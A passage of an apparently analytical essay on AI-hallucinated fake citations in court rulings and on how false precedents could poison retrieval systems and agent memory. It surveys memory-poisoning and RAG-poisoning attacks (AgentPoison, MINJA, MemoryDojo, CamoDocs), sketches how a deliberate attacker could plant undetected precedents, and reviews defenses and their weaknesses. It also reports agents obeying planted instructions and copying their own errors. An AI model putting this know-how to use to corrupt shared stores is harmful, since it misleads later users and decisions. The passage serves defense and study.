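Here F is the number of filings, r is the share that contain made-up material, and d is the chance that a court notices the material and writes about it, and that Charlotin learns of the decision. The database gives only the product of the three. If d were 90%, the 2,184 entries would represent about 2,400 filings with made-up material, and if it were 10%, about 21,800. An increase in entries could come from more use of AI, more carelessness or more watchful courts.

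*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates the rate of hallucinated citations in four large collections of scientific papers by tracking the share of citations that match no known publication. Some citations failed to match before language models existed, because of ordinary errors in reference lists and in the matching, so the study counts only the later increase as a sign of hallucination. A similar study of courts would need a random sample of filings, including ones that nobody challenged.

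In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases from the database that involved lawyers. Of the 129 firms and public offices responsible, half were lawyers working alone and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Heavy caseloads and little support could explain why small firms account for so many of these cases. But we also don't know how much litigation small firms handle, so we can't tell whether they make these mistakes more often than large ones.

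### Orders that a party's lawyer drafted

The few incidents in which the judge missed the fake case are the worrying ones for a retrieval system that learns from past decisions. In several of them, the judge had followed the common practice of asking one side's lawyer to draft the order and then signing it. The lawyer can copy a false citation from the brief into the order.

*Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a decision of the Court of Appeals of Georgia, concerns a divorce that a trial court granted in July 2022 after the husband served the papers by publishing a notice. The wife, who said she had moved to Texas, later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't made enough effort to find her. His lawyer's response cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The trial judge refused to reopen the case. The order, which the husband's lawyer appears to have drafted, cited two of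 the seven.

The wife pointed out the two fakes when she appealed. In reply, the lawyer ignored the point and gave 15 citations. Seven were to cases that didn't exist, and four were to real cases that had nothing to do with the argument. The lawyer cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees.

She had no transcript of the hearing. That would normally have been a serious obstacle, because appellate judges presume that a trial court followed the law unless the record shows otherwise. The two fake cases were enough to overcome that presumption, and the Court of Appeals ordered a new hearing. If she hadn't spotted them, the court would have presumed that the order followed the law.

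A similar failure occurred in *Payne v. State* (2026), a murder case that reached the Supreme Court of Georgia. A prosecutor used AI to write briefs opposing a new trial for Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence, and to draft the order denying it. The prosecutor didn't check the citations, and the trial judge issued the order in September 2025 with at least nine citations that were false or didn't support the point. According to Law & Crime, the state's draft was 37 pages long and the final order was 33, so someone had edited the text without catching the bad citations.

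At oral argument six months later, in March 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told the prosecutor that at least five cases cited in the order didn't exist and at least five other citations didn't support its claims, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Did a Clayton County prosecutor use artificial intelligence to craft a proposed order* (2026). The prosecutor first denied that the draft had contained these citations, then admitted relying on AI and identified twelve more bad citations in the trial-court briefs. The justices sent the case back for a new order and barred both sides' lawyers from drafting it.

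Five weeks after that ruling, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, the Court of Appeals criticized another order of this kind. Elletson (2026) reports in *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* that the order arose from three race discrimination suits by Black former principals. The plaintiffs' lawyer drafted the trial court's order, which cited at least one invented case. The order also misquoted real cases, applied the wrong body of law and ignored binding Georgia precedent, according to the appeal ruling quoted in Berman's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*. Because the order had so many faults, nobody can say how much the invented case contributed to the result.

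In *Campos and Munoz*, a California dispute over a dog, the losing side's lawyer copied a fake citation into the court's order. According to the law firm AALRR, Leslie Munoz's lawyer opposed shared custody by citing one invented case and one real case that didn't support the argument. The court ruled for Munoz, and the lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, drafted the order with both citations in it. Torres objected only on appeal. The appeal court agreed that the trial judge should not have relied on the fake case but let the order stand, because Torres's lawyer had submitted the draft without checking it.

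### Fakes from a court's own research

Courts have also cited nonexistent cases that no party had submitted. *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* began as a property dispute in Vijayawada, India, where the court had appointed a lawyer to inspect the land. The defendants asked the trial judge to reject the inspection report. In August 2025 the judge refused and cited four rulings, including one with the year 1071, as the higher courts reproduce it. The defendants' lawyer could not find any of the four by citation or by the parties' names.

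According to the Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, the judge explained that they had used an AI tool for the first time, believed its references were genuine, and looked for them in law reports and official databases only after the High Court asked. The High Court still upheld the decision because it considered the legal principles correct even without the fake cases. In February 2026, the Supreme Court of India put the inspection report on hold in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026) and described a decision based on fake judgments as misconduct, not an error of reasoning.

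A second Indian case shows that false authorities can survive an appeal. In the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), a bank wanted to start insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another company's loans. A director argued that the guarantee had ended when the company's liabilities moved elsewhere in a corporate reorganization. In August 2024, a tribunal in Mumbai ruled for the bank and cited six authorities. An appeal tribunal upheld the ruling in September 2025 and cited the same six.

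The director's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the authorities were fake, and the justices looked up all six. They could not find three of the cases. Two citations were correct, but the judgments didn't contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted. The sixth had the wrong name for a real judgment, and the paragraph quoted from it didn't exist. The bank swore that all six came from the tribunal's own research and that the bank's lawyers had supplied none of them.

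The tribunal may have reached the right result anyway. The appeal tribunal relied on a clause under which the guarantee would survive a merger. The Supreme Court set aside both rulings in July 2026 without expressing a view on the merits. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026) reports that, three months later, the court found nonexistent judgments in a set of cases that a party had filed.

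In the United States, two federal judges withdrew AI-assisted rulings in 2025 after litigants pointed out errors. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions* reports that a law clerk to Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used the AI search tool Perplexity to compile information from the case file, and an intern for Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT. Wingate's order named parties who weren't in the case and referred to declarations by four people unconnected to it, according to MeriTalk. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* notes that Neals's ruling attributed invented quotations to the defendants. The reported errors mostly involved facts and quotations, so checking that each cited case exists would have missed many of them. Both judges told the committee's chairman that the rulings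 had skipped their offices' usual review, according to Reuters (2025).

### Why the checks failed

A court relies on the lawyer who cites a case, the opponent, the judge and, if there is an appeal, more judges to catch a false authority. When one side drafts the order, the judge's check becomes less independent of the lawyer's, because the judge starts with that side's text, which already looks like a decision. Judges can edit the draft for length and tone but leave the citations unchanged, as seems to have happened in Payne's case.

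The opponent has the strongest reason to check the citations, but may be absent or have no lawyer. Above the Law's *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw* suggests that *Shahid* went wrong because the wife had no lawyer and the judge signed whatever one side submitted. The appellate judges did not record whether she had a lawyer at the hearing, so that part of the explanation is uncertain. Even opponents with lawyers can miss fake cases. Torres had a lawyer, and the school district in Henry County presumably did too.

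Checking also takes time. At five minutes per citation, the 15 in the *Shahid* appeal brief would take 75 minutes, and a busy judge may read several briefs a day. India's Supreme Court wrote that courts would face hardship if they had to verify every judgment lawyers cite. But none of the courts whose rulings are described here blamed the trial judge's workload, so we can only guess whether it contributed to these failures.

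The fake citations also look right because they have plausible names, volumes and page numbers, and some are partly real. The *Shahid* appeal brief gave two citations for an invented divorce case called *Miller v. Miller*. One of them leads to a real Georgia criminal appeal involving someone named Miller, so a reader who checked only the name would have accepted it.

Each reader may also assume that an earlier one has checked the citations. Suppose the opponent, the trial judge and the appeal judges each catch half of all false citations. If they check independently, one in eight gets past all three. If only one of them checks and the others trust the result, half get through. The appeal tribunal in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* probably trusted the first tribunal. The court's judgment also describes how supervising partners at Pinsent Masons, a law firm in Britain, missed a statutory quotation that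 AI had invented and a junior lawyer had accepted.

### Accident or attack?

An English judge dealt with an £89.4 million claim in which 18 of 45 citations were to cases that didn't exist. In a passage that the Andhra Pradesh High Court quotes, the judge wrote that false authorities can at first sight be explained only as a conscious attempt to mislead or an unacceptable failure to check.

Most of the evidence in the cases above points to a failure to check. The Georgia prosecutor and the Vijayawada judge admitted using AI output without verifying it, and Neals blamed an intern who had broken the rules of his chambers. In *Mata*, Judge Castel did find bad faith, but because the lawyers deliberately avoided the truth and made misleading statements once others had raised doubts. In *Shahid*, the Court of Appeals made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases into the order.

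The behavior also looks careless rather than deliberate. Someone forging precedents would be unlikely to cite 11 more fake authorities in reply to an opponent who had just exposed two. Torres's lawyer gained nothing by copying an invented case that hurt the client. These incidents show that false precedents can pass human checks and end up in real decisions, but they are not evidence that anyone is poisoning a precedent store.

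These records can't rule out deliberate forgery, because courts often infer the use of AI from how the citations look. Vaquill AI found that 321 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers list the tool as "implied" and 145 as "unidentified." A lawyer who forged a case on purpose could blame a chatbot and would probably appear in the database as another careless user, and a forgery that nobody noticed wouldn't appear at all.

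### What a deliberate attacker could do better

An attacker would have an obvious advantage over a careless lawyer, which is restraint. If each false citation has an independent chance c of being caught, the chance that at least one of n gives the game away is

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − c)^n

| False citations in the document | If c is 10% | If c is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 6, as in the Mumbai tribunal's ruling | 47% | 88% |
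| 11, as in the *Shahid* appeal brief | 69% | 98% |

The real difference is somewhat smaller than the table shows, because readers who check one citation will often check the rest, and those who skip the first may skip them all. But a single fake case among a dozen real ones would still be harder to detect than the clusters of fake cases that courts have been finding, and a real case with an invented holding would be even harder to detect.

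An attacker could also choose a dispute with no opponent, or one too small to justify an appeal, so that it would lack the kind of readers who caught the fakes in Georgia and India. By offering to draft the order, the attacker could put the fake case directly into the judge's text. Once issued, the order would be a genuine court record, and a system that checks only where its documents come from would accept it.

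An attacker may be able to get a false case cited without signing anything. Munoz's lawyer said the invented case came from a Reddit thread that Munoz had relied on. In another English case, quoted by the Andhra Pradesh High Court, a self-represented man said he had found his nonexistent authorities through a Google search for case law about mental health, and denied knowingly using AI. If people pick up false cases this way by accident, an attacker could post one where they are likely to look. The attacker would have little control over who used it, so this would suit an organization with many similar disputes better than a person with one.

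Careful forgery is still hard to keep up, because a real decision has a case file, parties, a judge and a copy held by the court, and an attacker who controls only a brief can't create these. Asking the party for a copy is a much weaker test. In *Mata*, the lawyers produced copies when asked, and a deliberate forger could make better ones, so the check has to start from a source the party didn't supply. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a US nonprofit, that compare AI's legal work with court records.

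An attacker also risks being identified, because a filing carries a name, and if a false authority wins the case, the loser has a reason to read it closely on appeal. Penalties for carelessness have been modest: the maximum available in *Shahid* was $2,500, and the lawyer in *Payne* was suspended for six months from practicing before the state's highest court. A lawyer who deliberately forged a precedent would risk losing their career. Someone without a law license has less to lose, and many of the recent entries for self-represented litigants in Charlotin's database record only a warning.

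Even an independent source can be wrong. In *Gharavi v. Google*, decided in California in January 2026, a lawyer's declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that didn't exist. The citation came from Bloomberg Law, a commercial legal information service. The judge refused to impose sanctions because relying on that service was neither reckless nor dishonest.

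## How a false case spreads to later decisions

Legal publishers can spread an invented case even when the court that printed it meant it as a warning. In June 2023, Judge Castel's opinion punishing the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* discussed their fake cases by name and attached a copy of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The copy had a watermark warning against citing or quoting it as legal authority. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both took in the full text anyway and turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days, both companies had added disclaimers and replaced the text with a picture of the document, which is still readable but doesn't show up in an ordinary text search.

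Even people who know that a case is fake can pass it on. Judge Castel notes in *Mata v. Avianca* that when the plaintiff's lawyers faced sanctions, their defense counsel listed three of the fake cases in the table of authorities in the first version of a brief. Counsel soon caught the mistake and corrected it themselves.

### What the quarantine achieved

Lexis and Westlaw now put a notice above any decision they know contains fake citations. They leave the court's words unchanged and, apart from occasional mistakes, don't link the fake citations. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a new notice with a warning triangle and planned to let readers jump to the first suspected fake. At the time, its older notice appeared on 889 decisions and Westlaw's appeared on 797.

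By then, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 times by Westlaw's. Only one, the federal appeals court in *Fletcher v. Experian*, had cited *Varghese*, and it did so to illustrate the danger while disciplining a lawyer.

This is encouraging, but *Varghese* was about the easiest fake to contain because a judge had exposed it in a famous opinion. That publicity may have protected later courts more than the missing links did. Quarantine can't begin until someone notices the fake, and the order in *Shahid* would have looked like any other decision until the appeal. Westlaw's notice also attributes the citations to a party or its lawyer rather than to the court, which would be wrong for an order whose judge relied on them.

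A notice written for people may not reach a language model. If a retrieval system cuts a decision into chunks, it can fetch the paragraph with the fake citation without the notice. Software that looks for the notice can fail too. The law librarian who wrote UNC's account had set up an alert that searched for Westlaw's wording, but it stopped working when Westlaw changed that wording.

### A system that learns from its own decisions

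If a planted case causes a wrong decision in a system that stores its own decisions, as CaseLaw does, that decision may become a precedent. The new precedent is about a real post, has the right date and comes from the system itself, so checking its origin would not reveal a problem.

Suppose a forum bans paid advertising, and imagine a scale from 1, an undisguised advertisement, to 10, an advertisement written as a personal story. Moderators have removed five advertisements, at points 1 to 5. The system lets every stored case within three points of a new post vote, and it stores each decision it makes. An attacker plants one case, an advertisement at point 10 with the label "keep," and then submits four more advertisements:

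| New post | Votes to remove | Votes to keep | Decision | Vote that a post at point 6 would now get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 3–0 to remove |
| At point 9 | 0 | 1 | Keep | 3–1 to remove |
| At point 8 | 1 | 2 | Keep | 3–2 to remove |
| At point 7 | 2 | 3 | Keep | 3–3 |
| At point 7 again | 2 | 4 | Keep | 4–3 to keep |

The attacker planted one false case, and the system produced the other four. CaseLaw's audits would slow the spread, but they would probably miss four wrong decisions in a large batch.

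The attack depends on starting where genuine cases are scarce. If the first new post had been at point 7, the system would have removed it by 2–1 and stored another correct precedent. If moderators had removed posts at points 8 and 9 beforehand, the planted case would have lost its first vote by 2–1 and the next similar vote by 3–1. Voting strengthens whichever side already leads, so the error stops spreading when correct cases outnumber false ones around each new post.

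A language model that reads the precedents may sometimes follow a false one even when it is in the minority. Whether the error spreads then depends on how many new false cases each existing one produces. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, split one round of a similar process into three probabilities. Multiplying these by the number of later decisions gives a rough growth rate:

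R = n × q × α × η

Each false case produces an average of R = nqαη more. In this formula, n is the number of decisions the system makes while the false case is in the store, q is the chance that a decision retrieves it, α is the chance that such a decision then comes out wrong, and η is the chance that the system stores the wrong decision. If n is 50, q is 10%, α is 30% and the system stores everything, R is 1.5 and the error spreads. If reviewers reject half of the wrong decisions, R falls to 0.75 and the error dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.75), or four, false cases, including the planted one.

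Wang and colleagues analyze only one round and caution that α alone is not a growth factor. R would also change over time. More false cases among the search results would make a wrong decision more likely, while a growing number of correct cases would make the false ones harder to retrieve.

### Errors that spread without an attacker

The best evidence on this kind of feedback comes from AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Many agents store records of past tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for a new task, much as a moderation system retrieves precedents. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three such agents, which answered questions about hospital records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on computer networks. They measured the share of tasks each agent got right under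 four rules for adding to its memory:

| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything it did | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The first two agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing. The more a new task resembled an old one, the more closely the agents copied the old answer, including its mistakes, and they then stored the copies.

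The rule in the last row imitates a careful human reviewer, and the errors faded under it. The driving agent at first did worse than a version whose examples the researchers had replaced with correct ones, but it overtook that version after about 2,000 tasks. Approval by a language model was less reliable: it improved the hospital agent but made the driving agent worse. The strict rule would be hard to apply in a normative system because a borderline post has no reference answer to check against.

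Agents can also reproduce errors through the general lessons they draw from their work. Wang and colleagues had agents write themselves advice before a task, then either discard it or store it for later tasks. In all four combinations of model and task, the agents that discarded their advice succeeded more often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. This result is consistent with mistaken lessons producing new ones but doesn't prove it, because old advice may just fit new tasks badly.

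### Planting records in an agent's memory

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attack that requires permission to write to the agent's memory. The planted records share a short phrase, the trigger. The researchers tuned it so that any question containing it would have an embedding close to those of the planted records and far from those of all other records. They planted 20 records among about 23,000 in a driving agent's memory, four among 10,000 passages for a question-answering agent, and two among 700 in a hospital agent's memory.

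When the question contained the trigger, the agent retrieved only planted records in 81.2% of tests on average, and the attack achieved its final aim, such as a simulated collision, in 62.6%. Accuracy on questions without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point. Someone has to put the trigger in the question, so the attack best suits people who will ask it themselves.

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user can poison an agent's memory without write access to it. Their attack, MINJA, makes the agent write the harmful records itself. For example, the attacker asks a hospital agent about one patient and adds a false reason to look up a different patient instead. The agent repeats the false reason in its reasoning, answers with the wrong patient's data, and stores the exchange. The attacker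 then asks similar questions, including less and less of the false reason. The agent retrieves its own earlier answers and keeps making the substitution, until the memory holds ordinary-looking questions with wrong answers. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records and may look up the wrong person.

The researchers used 10 or 15 such questions for each target and mixed them with questions from other users. Across hospital, shopping and question-answering agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attempts to store a harmful record succeeded. The records then misled the agent on 76.8% of the other users' questions about the target. The hospital and question-answering agents stored every exchange. The shopping agent stored only purchases that the user judged successful, which gives little protection when the user is the attacker.

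MINJA works only if users share one memory. Many agents could prevent the attack by giving each user a separate memory, but that would defeat the purpose of a precedent store, which is to let one person's case guide another's. Having more genuine records in the memory sometimes weakened the attack. On one hospital dataset, its success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of other users' questions rose from 25 to 100. On a second hospital dataset and in the shopping test, the rate stayed above 80%.

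An agent may also store harmful records after reading a document. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, gave a data-analysis agent a file that looked like ordinary documentation but contained code. The agent ran the code, which built a memory of 100 sound records and 10 that presented unsafe shortcuts as proven successes. Over 12 ordinary requests, the unsafe records made up 23 of the 48 that the agent retrieved. These figures don't show whether the agent followed the unsafe records. The attacker had also written the 100 sound records, so the unsafe ones were not tested in a memory that had grown through real use.

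In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed agents for much longer. They added a hostile instruction to one tool result, such as an email, and then let the agent carry on with other tasks. They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. Depending on the system, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs. When they tuned the instruction to each system, the range rose to 30.1% to 71.0%.

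The tuned attack was weaker when the agent's memory already held about 50 unrelated conversations. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and in one system it never did. But these runs averaged about 22 tasks, so even a low success rate per task could affect many runs. With the memory system Memora, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

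None of these attacks targeted a system that decides what is allowed. MINJA is most similar to the advertising example, because in both, the attacker submits ordinary-looking requests and the system writes the false precedents.

### Why deleting the first case leaves the rest

Suppose the forum's moderators find and delete the planted advertisement at point 10. A post at point 6 still wins by 4–3, because the planted case was too far away to vote on it. Its votes come from the four wrong decisions that the planted case led to, and moderators would have to delete two of those to restore the correct result.

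They may also have trouble finding every decision the planted case affected. The system counted the planted case's vote when it decided on the posts at points 7, 8 and 9, so a record of past votes would identify those posts. The record would not directly identify a post the system kept at point 6, which the planted case affected only through the other three.

*MemoryDojo* found that 37% to 63% of later sessions that retrieved some form of the tuned instruction retrieved such a descendant (a newly written or rewritten entry), depending on the memory system. In those cases, deleting the original just before the session would still have left the agent at least one harmful entry to read. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same message may also look like an established requirement.

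*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deleting poisoned records stops the harm they cause. The researchers attacked agents that turn records of past tasks into skills, which are reusable procedures stored separately. Skills made from poisoned records led to violations in 10 of 25 test tasks, and in 8 of 25 after the researchers deleted the records. The deletion left the skills unchanged, so the difference of two tasks may be chance. The study used one model and counted a violation when the agent selected a harmful skill, without running the skill on a live service.

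The rewriting also made the poisoning harder to detect. A language model acting as a safety checker flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills that one system made from them, partly because the skills had harmless-sounding names and descriptions. A decision that restates a planted case's holding in different words could be harder to recognize for a similar reason.

An agent can learn a harmful rule from records that are all accurate. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes successful programming tasks that all include the same small step, which discards a table's row labels. The step is harmless in each task, but the agent turns it into standing advice and later applies it where it causes a failure. Precedents could go wrong in the same way if a series of exceptions, each right on its facts, led to a general rule that was wrong. Deleting any one of those exceptions would do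 little to correct the rule.

Copies in other formats make deletion even harder. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that a deleted fact may survive in logs, summaries, embeddings and the memories of other agents. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) found that deleting a memory in mem0, an open-source memory tool, writes the old text into a second, unencrypted database. Correcting a record instead of deleting it doesn't solve the problem, because a procedure can keep following the old version of a preference, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out.

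One remedy is to record which earlier texts each new one drew on, then delete a false case along with everything derived from it, but this can also remove a great deal of sound material. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which a model wrote memories from long conversations and the researchers then deleted 1% of the original messages, along with every memory that depended on them. This erased 73.0% of the model's memories when it had summarized whole sessions, but 3.8% when it had written each memory from only four messages.

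## Filtering planted text and limiting its influence

A false case is hard to remove once later decisions rely on it, so researchers have looked for ways to stop planted text before it affects an answer. Some defenses check the wording of each text, while others compare the retrieved texts with one another or monitor the model as it processes them. The main tests use factual questions, so they provide limited evidence about how well the defenses work on rules and cases. Several defenses assume that genuine sources agree, which is often untrue of precedents.

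### Checking the wording

A perplexity filter discards texts whose perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts them, is above a set cutoff, because text written to fool a search may read strangely. In *PoisonedRAG*'s 2024 tests, any cutoff that caught most of the planted texts also discarded many honest ones, probably because the planted texts were fluent. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also found that the perplexity scores of planted and honest texts overlapped considerably.

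PoisonedRAG tested two other simple checks. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because the model had written each passage separately. Paraphrasing each question before the search weakened the attack only modestly, lowering its success rate on HotpotQA from 99% to 93%.

In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the perplexity and paraphrasing tests with newer attacks, including their own, also called CamoDocs. On HotpotQA, four attacks succeeded 64% to 86% of the time despite a perplexity filter and 65% to 85% despite paraphrasing. The filter was very lenient because its cutoff, about 20,500, was the highest perplexity of any honest text the search returned. CamoDocs texts averaged only about 400 when the old model GPT-2 scored them. A stricter cutoff would presumably catch more of them, since some of their wording is visibly odd, but it would also discard honest text.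 A precedent store full of slang or old legal prose could lose a lot of material.

A check that needs less computation worked much better against the older attacks. Jung and colleagues discarded any retrieved text that contained a near-copy of the question. PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and a prompt injection attack all copy the question into the planted text so that it ranks well, and with the check in place, none of them succeeded more than 12% of the time. Without an attack, the check lowered accuracy by almost nothing on HotpotQA and Natural Questions and by about three points on MS MARCO. CamoDocs doesn't copy the question, and it still succeeded 75% to 78% of the time on HotpotQA, about 40% on Natural Questions and 26% to 28% on MS MARCO.

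This check discards texts that repeat the question, so it depends on legitimate texts rarely doing so. That is a poor assumption for precedents. In a moderation system, the question is a post, and the best precedent may be the same advertisement that moderators removed last week, so the check would discard the cases that apply most clearly.

Jung and colleagues also had a safety model judge whether each retrieved text was legitimate evidence. This check helped most against planted commands, which still succeeded 25% to 40% of the time on three open models. The CorruptRAG attack, which plants only a false claim, succeeded 51% to 74% of the time.

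### Comparing the retrieved texts with each other

An attacker who plants several texts for one question usually writes them all the same way, so their embeddings lie close together. To find them, TrustRAG sorts the retrieved texts into two groups by their embeddings and discards a group whose members are suspiciously similar. It also measures shared wording, which helps it avoid discarding genuine texts when only one text is planted.

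The language model then writes down relevant information from its training and compares it with the remaining texts. It sets aside texts that are irrelevant or seem false, then bases its answer on either the information from its training or the texts still left, whichever it rates as more reliable. The whole process takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG against PoisonedRAG with a small Llama 3.1 model on Natural Questions:

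| Share of retrieved texts that are planted | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, TrustRAG | Correct answers, TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 82% |
| 20% | 73% | 9% | 82% |
| 60% | 97% | 1% | 84% |
| 100% | 98% | 2% | 83% |

These figures are impressive, but the last column shows that the system was as accurate when every retrieved text was planted as when none was. With only planted texts to draw on, it must have answered mainly from the model's memory, so the test shows little about questions that the model can't answer without retrieval.

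Jung and colleagues tested such questions with NeoQA, a collection of news articles about invented events. Without any attack, TrustRAG discarded 91% of the retrieved texts, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%, close to the 3% that the model scored with no texts. Changing the similarity threshold never raised accuracy above 13%. On HotpotQA, an older dataset whose facts the model had partly learned in training, TrustRAG discarded 13% of the texts and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. A new court decision is like the invented news because the model can't have learned about it in training.

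Zhou and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defense. They removed the question from the planted texts and varied the texts' style and reasoning, but the attack never succeeded more than 14% of the time. CamoDocs, which spreads its texts out to avoid forming a tight group, did better. On HotpotQA it succeeded 23% to 29% of the time against three open models, 24% against GPT-5.4-mini and 8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. CorruptRAG did about as well against the open models, succeeding 26% to 30% of the time, though it wasn't designed to evade TrustRAG. It plants only one text per question, and a single text can't form a cluster.

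Some filters rest on the opposite assumption, that the most unusual text is the planted one. Jung and colleagues tested one that always discards the two most unusual of five retrieved texts, even when nobody has attacked the store. They had planted ten texts per question, and these took most of the five places, so an honest text was often among the most unusual. Against this filter, the CamoDocs attack succeeded 76% of the time on HotpotQA.

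### Answering from each text separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defense called RobustRAG, which limits how much any one retrieved text can affect the answer instead of trying to identify the planted text. Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved texts into a single prompt, where one planted text can discredit the others. RobustRAG has the model answer from each text separately, allowing "I don't know" as a response, and then combines the answers.

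For multiple-choice questions, the answers are votes. Suppose a search returns ten texts, and six of the separate answers say that an act is allowed, three say that it is forbidden, and one is "I don't know." Planted texts push out the lowest-ranked honest ones, and in the worst case for the defender those had said "allowed":

| Planted texts | Honest votes left (allowed–forbidden) | Result after the planted votes |
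|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–3 | 5–4, allowed |
| 2 | 4–3 | 4–5, forbidden |

In general, let k' be the number of planted texts, and count only the votes from the honest texts that remain. If s_1 is the number of votes for the leading answer and s_2 the number for the runner-up, the result cannot change as long as

s_1 − s_2 > k'

This holds because each planted text can add at most one vote to the runner-up. In the example, a lead of two votes is enough to withstand one planted text, but a lead of one is not enough to withstand two. The guarantee holds even if the attacker fully knows the defense, the model and the question. Nearest-neighbor votes have a similar guarantee, but here the votes come from a language model reading each text.

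Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each separate answer and counts each word at most once per answer. It keeps the words whose counts reach a threshold, and the model answers the question from those words alone.

If the threshold is two and one text is planted, a word that appears in no honest answer cannot pass the filter, but the attacker can still decide whether words with exactly one honest mention pass. To prove that an answer is safe, Xiang and colleagues run the model on every combination of words the attacker could produce and check that the answer is always correct. If there are too many combinations to try, they count the question as unprotected. Another version, for longer answers, adds up the model's probabilities for each next word across the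 separate readings, so one planted text can shift any word's total by at most one.

### What the guarantee costs

Xiang and colleagues tested two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, with ten retrieved texts per question:

| Task | Correct without an attack | Guaranteed correct with one planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, recent news | 78% to 81% | 69% to 71% |
| Short answers, recent news | 61% to 71% | 31% to 38% |
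| Short answers, Natural Questions | 53% to 62% | 26% to 36% |

The guaranteed figures are lower limits, and actual attacks did less damage than those limits allow. On the short-answer tasks, two known attacks succeeded 37% to 97% of the time without the defense and 3% to 15% with it. The guarantee weakens as the number of planted texts grows and disappears when they make up half the results.

In these tests, RobustRAG reduced accuracy only slightly on most short-answer questions. The loss was larger for short biographies, where Mistral's quality score fell from 78 to 65 with keywords. Zhou and colleagues measured much larger losses with GPT-4o. Without an attack, RobustRAG lowered the model's accuracy from 82% to 54% on HotpotQA, from 76% to 45% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 56% on MS MARCO. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, which a model can't combine if it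 reads the articles one at a time. Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG takes 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, while Zhou and colleagues report 11 to 12 times.

The guarantee also holds only if enough honest texts answer the question. In Jung and colleagues' tests, CorruptRAG's single planted text succeeded against RobustRAG 20% to 74% of the time on three open models. The system retrieved only five texts, and the model probably answered "I don't know" from many of the honest ones. The keyword threshold falls when few texts give an answer, so one planted claim can get through. Rare issues are therefore the least protected, as in an ordinary vote. CamoDocs and PoisonedRAG planted ten texts per question, enough to take most of the five places, and no vote can work when most of the retrieved texts are planted.

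### Monitoring the model's internal activity

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of poisoning in a language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. It records the activations at the last word fragment of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. A small neural network, trained on examples of correct and poisoned answers, compares these activations with those of 100 labeled examples and gives the answer the same label as the closest example.

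Across five models and three sets of questions, RevPRAG detected 97% to 99.9% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of the correct ones. It did about as well when only one of the five retrieved texts was planted, and on open-ended questions such as how to make a relationship last. The models were small and are now old; the newest was Llama 3 8B.

If poisoned answers were rare, most alarms would still be false, as with automatic checks for hidden text in court filings. RevPRAG also needs access to the model's activations, so the company that runs a closed model could use it, but a court or platform that rents the model could not. Tan and colleagues used three published attacks, none designed to evade the detector, and they acknowledge that releasing their code may help attackers adapt.

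It isn't clear what the detector has learned to recognize. Its training examples were correct answers based on accurate texts and wrong answers based on planted ones. The activations might reflect a conflict between the text and what the model learned in training, and a genuine change in the law could cause the same conflict.

### Finding the responsible passage afterwards

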